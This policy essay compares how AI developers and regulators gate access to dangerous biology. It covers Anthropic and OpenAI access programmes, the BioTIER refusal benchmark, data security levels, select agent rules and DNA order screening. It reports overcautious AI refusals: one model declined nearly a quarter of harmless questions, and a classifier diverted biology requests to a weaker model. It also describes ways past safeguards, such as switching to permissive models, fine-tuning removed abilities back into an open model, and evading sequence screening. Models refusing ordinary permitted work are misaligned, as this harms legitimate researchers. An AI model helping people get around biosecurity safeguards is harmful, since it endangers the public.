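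Their first remedy is to negotiate guarantees of access. These would have to come from the US government, since Anthropic can't promise a customer that it will disobey an order. A useful guarantee might provide 30 days' notice, or exempt hospitals and power companies in allied countries, as the letter of 26 June exempted selected American ones. A future president could break it, though that would do some damage to relations with allies.

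Countries could also run models on computers they control. This would protect them if a foreign company switched off its service, but they would still need a model to run. Sending a closed model's weights to a British data centre would be an export in the ordinary sense, so the US government would have to approve it first.

An open-weight model avoids that problem because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Woodward and Rogoyski find that such models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. The best ones are Chinese, so an ally that adopts one to avoid needing American permission will depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions, and may face pressure from Washington to stop using them. For a hospital that has just lost access to its American model, an older Chinese one may still be much better than nothing, provided its staff have tested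 it beforehand.

Neighbouring countries could pool money and computers to cover costs that none of them could bear alone, and they could train and keep more specialists. Both will take years. The last remedy, basic security, can start immediately, and no foreign government can withdraw it.

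## Does the same answer hold for biology?

A software company can repair a serious flaw within days and send the repair to millions of computers. Vaccines take far longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record by reaching the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Drugs usually take even longer, 10 to 15 years from choosing a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The head start that Anthropic gave software makers in April lasted a little under five months, too short to get a new vaccine to the public. The case for admitting biologists to a restricted model therefore rests mostly on the value of their ordinary research, and much less on giving them a head start over attackers.

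Mistakes are also harder to undo. A hospital can rebuild its network after an attack, at great expense, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread from person to person. When the possible harm is that large, a ban can be better than even a strict check on users, and this seems to favour the same limits for everyone. But an attacker also needs a laboratory and living material, and governments can control both. Most professional biologists also work for institutions, many of which have safety committees that review risky experiments, while freelance penetration testers have no comparable oversight.

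### What a model adds to a laboratory

An exploit is ready to use once a model has written it, whereas instructions for working with a pathogen have no effect until someone with skill, equipment and materials carries them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the experiments on how much AI helps and concludes that it helps more with work on a computer than in a lab.

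In one randomised study, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virology. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than the others, though they made modest gains on some intermediate steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the models are now well over a year old. The difference was much larger in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, where novices using a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities.

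These findings weaken the case for identity checks in biology. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Organised groups can also pool their skills and equipment. A check on profession and employer therefore admits the people best able to act on a dangerous answer and mostly turns away people who couldn't do much with it. Competent hackers are dangerous too, but they can act without access to an employer's laboratory.

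In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked multiple accounts over possible weapons work (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Some of the users were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic described their use as the kind that "could support" weapons development, which does not show that they intended it. Still, a university job would have been poor evidence that their requests were safe.

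### Who can use the biology models

On 7 August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer patients' questions about test results and students' questions about coursework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It gave two examples of why dangerous and beneficial research are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

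In late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was still building with the US government. By the end of November, life scientists could apply for access to the newest restricted model through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme loosens the biology safeguards on the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but does not remove them all.

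For some scientists, looser safeguards may matter more than the stronger model. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the more widely available Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. One test can't represent all of biology, but on this one an approved scientist with Opus would have done nearly as well. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle for a drug company with secret molecules, because Mythos 5.2 is subject to 30-day data retention and the temporary exemption Anthropic lists covers only eligible customers of the cyber programme.

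OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, in April to qualified business customers in the United States and in September to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan, and buying a subscription is not enough to get access. Organisations request biology access to general models through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for projects such as disease surveillance. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions a less restricted service and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

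| Programme | Who may apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals at vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes biology research | General models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Business customers and US university laboratories | A specialised model for biology and drug discovery |
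| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that already have a contract with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

OpenAI asks more of a biology customer's employer than of the scientist. Under its terms for general models, the organisation declares which internal controls it has, such as channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer must cover outsiders' claims if anyone uses the access in breach of the terms. This approach suits the risk, because a colleague is more likely than an AI company to notice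 that a virologist has started working alone at night. It works badly for a two-person start-up, or for a laboratory without compliance staff in a poor country. Biologists generally need the backing of an institution, whereas a security researcher who works alone can apply for the lower levels of the cyber programmes.

Both companies forbid anyone to work on biological weapons. For other biology work, the limits on approved scientists are less clear than in cybersecurity, where Anthropic publishes a list of activities that are prohibited in every tier. OpenAI's biology terms list permitted purposes, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but not the topics that remain closed to approved customers. A detailed public list of the most dangerous topics would show an attacker what to look for, which is a good reason to be vague. But the vagueness also means that a scientist may learn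 that a topic is closed only when a request is refused.

### BioTIER's three levels

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a boundary that developers could share and provides a benchmark to test whether models keep to it. Most of the team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The paper argues that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could help cause a catastrophe, so developers should stop blocking whole subjects and concentrate on that fraction.

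| Level | Content | Who should get it | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics, such as ways around biosecurity checks | Nobody, except vetted testers of the safeguards | 249 |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed methods that scientists need and attackers could misuse | Verified scientists under institutional oversight | 149 |
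| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus general or widely known facts about risky topics | Everyone | 144 |

The top level is a capability-based limit, which Marshall and colleagues would enforce both by leaving the material out of the training data and by having the model refuse the questions. Access at the middle level depends on the user's identity. Because the benchmark separately labels questions about the most tightly regulated pathogens, developers could also keep those questions closed to some verified scientists. Marshall and colleagues accept that the middle level is not ready for use. Scientists may share their logins, institutions supervise their staff to very different standards, and verifying someone's identity does not show what they intend.

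Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions, and each question passed three rounds of review. The questions range from a single casual sentence to several paragraphs of research background, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. The researchers asked 52 models every question ten times. A panel of three models voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer counted as help even if it came with a warning.

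### How the 52 models did

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted levels but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The strictest Claude models' wrong refusals were mostly on topics near the boundary between harmless and restricted questions, so a biosafety trainer would encounter them far more often than a botany student. At the other extreme, one model refused only 5.6% of the restricted questions, and no open-weight model refused even half of them.

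A refusal score is weak evidence of how well a model would work in a system of graded access, because the testers never told the models who was asking. Under the benchmark's rules, a model that refused every question in the top level but helped everyone with the middle level would score about 63%, and so would some models that helped with many of the most dangerous questions. Separate scores for the two levels would be more useful to a developer that wants to open the middle level to scientists.

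The researchers retested four models on 2 July, after first testing them in the spring.

| Model | Restricted questions refused, first test | Restricted questions refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The study's most encouraging result is that Gemini came to refuse many more of the restricted questions while still answering nearly the same number of harmless ones. Better-targeted refusals can therefore do part of what identity checks are meant to do. But Grok and GPT-5.5 became more permissive over the same period. A university that chose a model in May for its safeguards could have had noticeably different ones by July.

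One company's safeguards also achieve little if a user can switch to another company's model. The least cautious model alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Nearly all of the 52 models had weak safeguards on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety, and most answered every question about it.

These figures overstate the danger in one way, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and a weak model's confident reply may be useless in a laboratory. But the researchers also did not try jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so the figures leave out some of the danger.

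### Controlling the data that models learn from

Refusals can't control how people use a model they have downloaded, and many biological models are open. These are often specialised programs that predict or design proteins and genes, not chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading biological tools, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the open model's training data. Other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, and it gained a modest part of the missing ability.

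Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, conclude that the data itself needs protection. In February they proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and people.
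- Level 2 covers data linking animal viruses to traits such as the species they can infect.
- Level 3 covers data linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread.
- Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms.

The controls get stricter at each level. They include physical security keys, tamper-resistant records of who used the data, limits on how much one person can download, and decoy files that no legitimate project would need. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that the data never leaves. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Any model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay too. English researchers already study patients' medical records this way, though rarely with training runs as large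 as those for modern AI.

Like BioTIER, this plan puts capability before identity. The data's expected effect on a model determines its level, and the identity of the person requesting it is considered only after that. The plan could also make open-weight models safer to publish, because an attacker who downloads one would lack the data needed to restore its missing abilities.

But the plan covers only newly created data, and scientists have already published a great deal. It also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict certain viral traits from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revising. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major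 outbreak, when scientists everywhere need the data quickly. This is sensible, but the data would then be as hard to take back as any other publication.

### What the select agent rules add

The United States has long combined a list of dangers with checks on people, though it does this for organisms, not information. Under the select agent rules, the health and agriculture departments list several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, name a responsible official, keep records and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who needs access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and approval lasts at most three years. Approved scientists still need separate permission for certain experiments.

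The checks apply only to organisms that are dangerous enough, so a biologist who studies harmless yeast never faces them. The laboratory has to qualify as well as the scientist. Unlike the AI companies' programmes, these rules are law, so a scientist can't avoid them by going to a competing supplier.

The worst known case involving such an organism also shows that credentials prove little. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any test of profession, employer and legitimate need. Regulators have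 since required employers to assess people's suitability both before and while they work with the most dangerous agents. OpenAI's demand for a named person who watches for insider threats follows similar reasoning.

AI developers can't copy the whole system used to control dangerous organisms. Inspectors can compare a freezer's contents with the records, but a model's answer leaves no physical sample to check and can be copied in a second. A list of named organisms is also less useful for judging something nobody has made before, and one fear about biological AI is that it could help people make such things.

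### How DNA suppliers check orders and customers

A scientist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Chan and colleagues consider this step a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Careful suppliers compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a plausible use for the DNA. They ask questions about the buyer if the sequence is suspicious, and process orders for harmless genes quickly.

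Tests have found serious gaps in screening. In a controlled test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers sent researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised fragments of a past pandemic virus. The buyers were real scientists, so this is stronger evidence about how suppliers check sequences than about how they check people. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Wittmann and colleagues used freely available programs to design altered versions of dangerous proteins. Existing screening tools missed some of them, and the researchers then worked with four companies on fixes that improved detection. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the test could not show how many would have worked.

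The tools missed these designs because they mainly look for similarity to known threats, and an altered protein may do the same thing with a different sequence. Many specialists want screening to predict a sequence's function instead, but this is still difficult. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues built a classifier of this kind and tested it on safe stand-ins for hazardous sequences. It caught 72% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless sequences. At that rate, a supplier with 10,000 harmless orders would have to investigate about 110 false alarms. Checking the customer helps most here, because a known vaccine laboratory can explain an odd order with one phone call.

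American rules on buying synthetic DNA are weaker than those for select agents. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It relied on the government's power over research grants, so it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A supplier that spends money on screening can therefore lose business to one that doesn't, much as a cautious AI developer can lose users to a permissive one.

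Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no supplier sees the order. The manufacturer can build sequence screening into the machine and vet the first buyer, but then has to trust that buyer to control who uses the machine and who buys it next.
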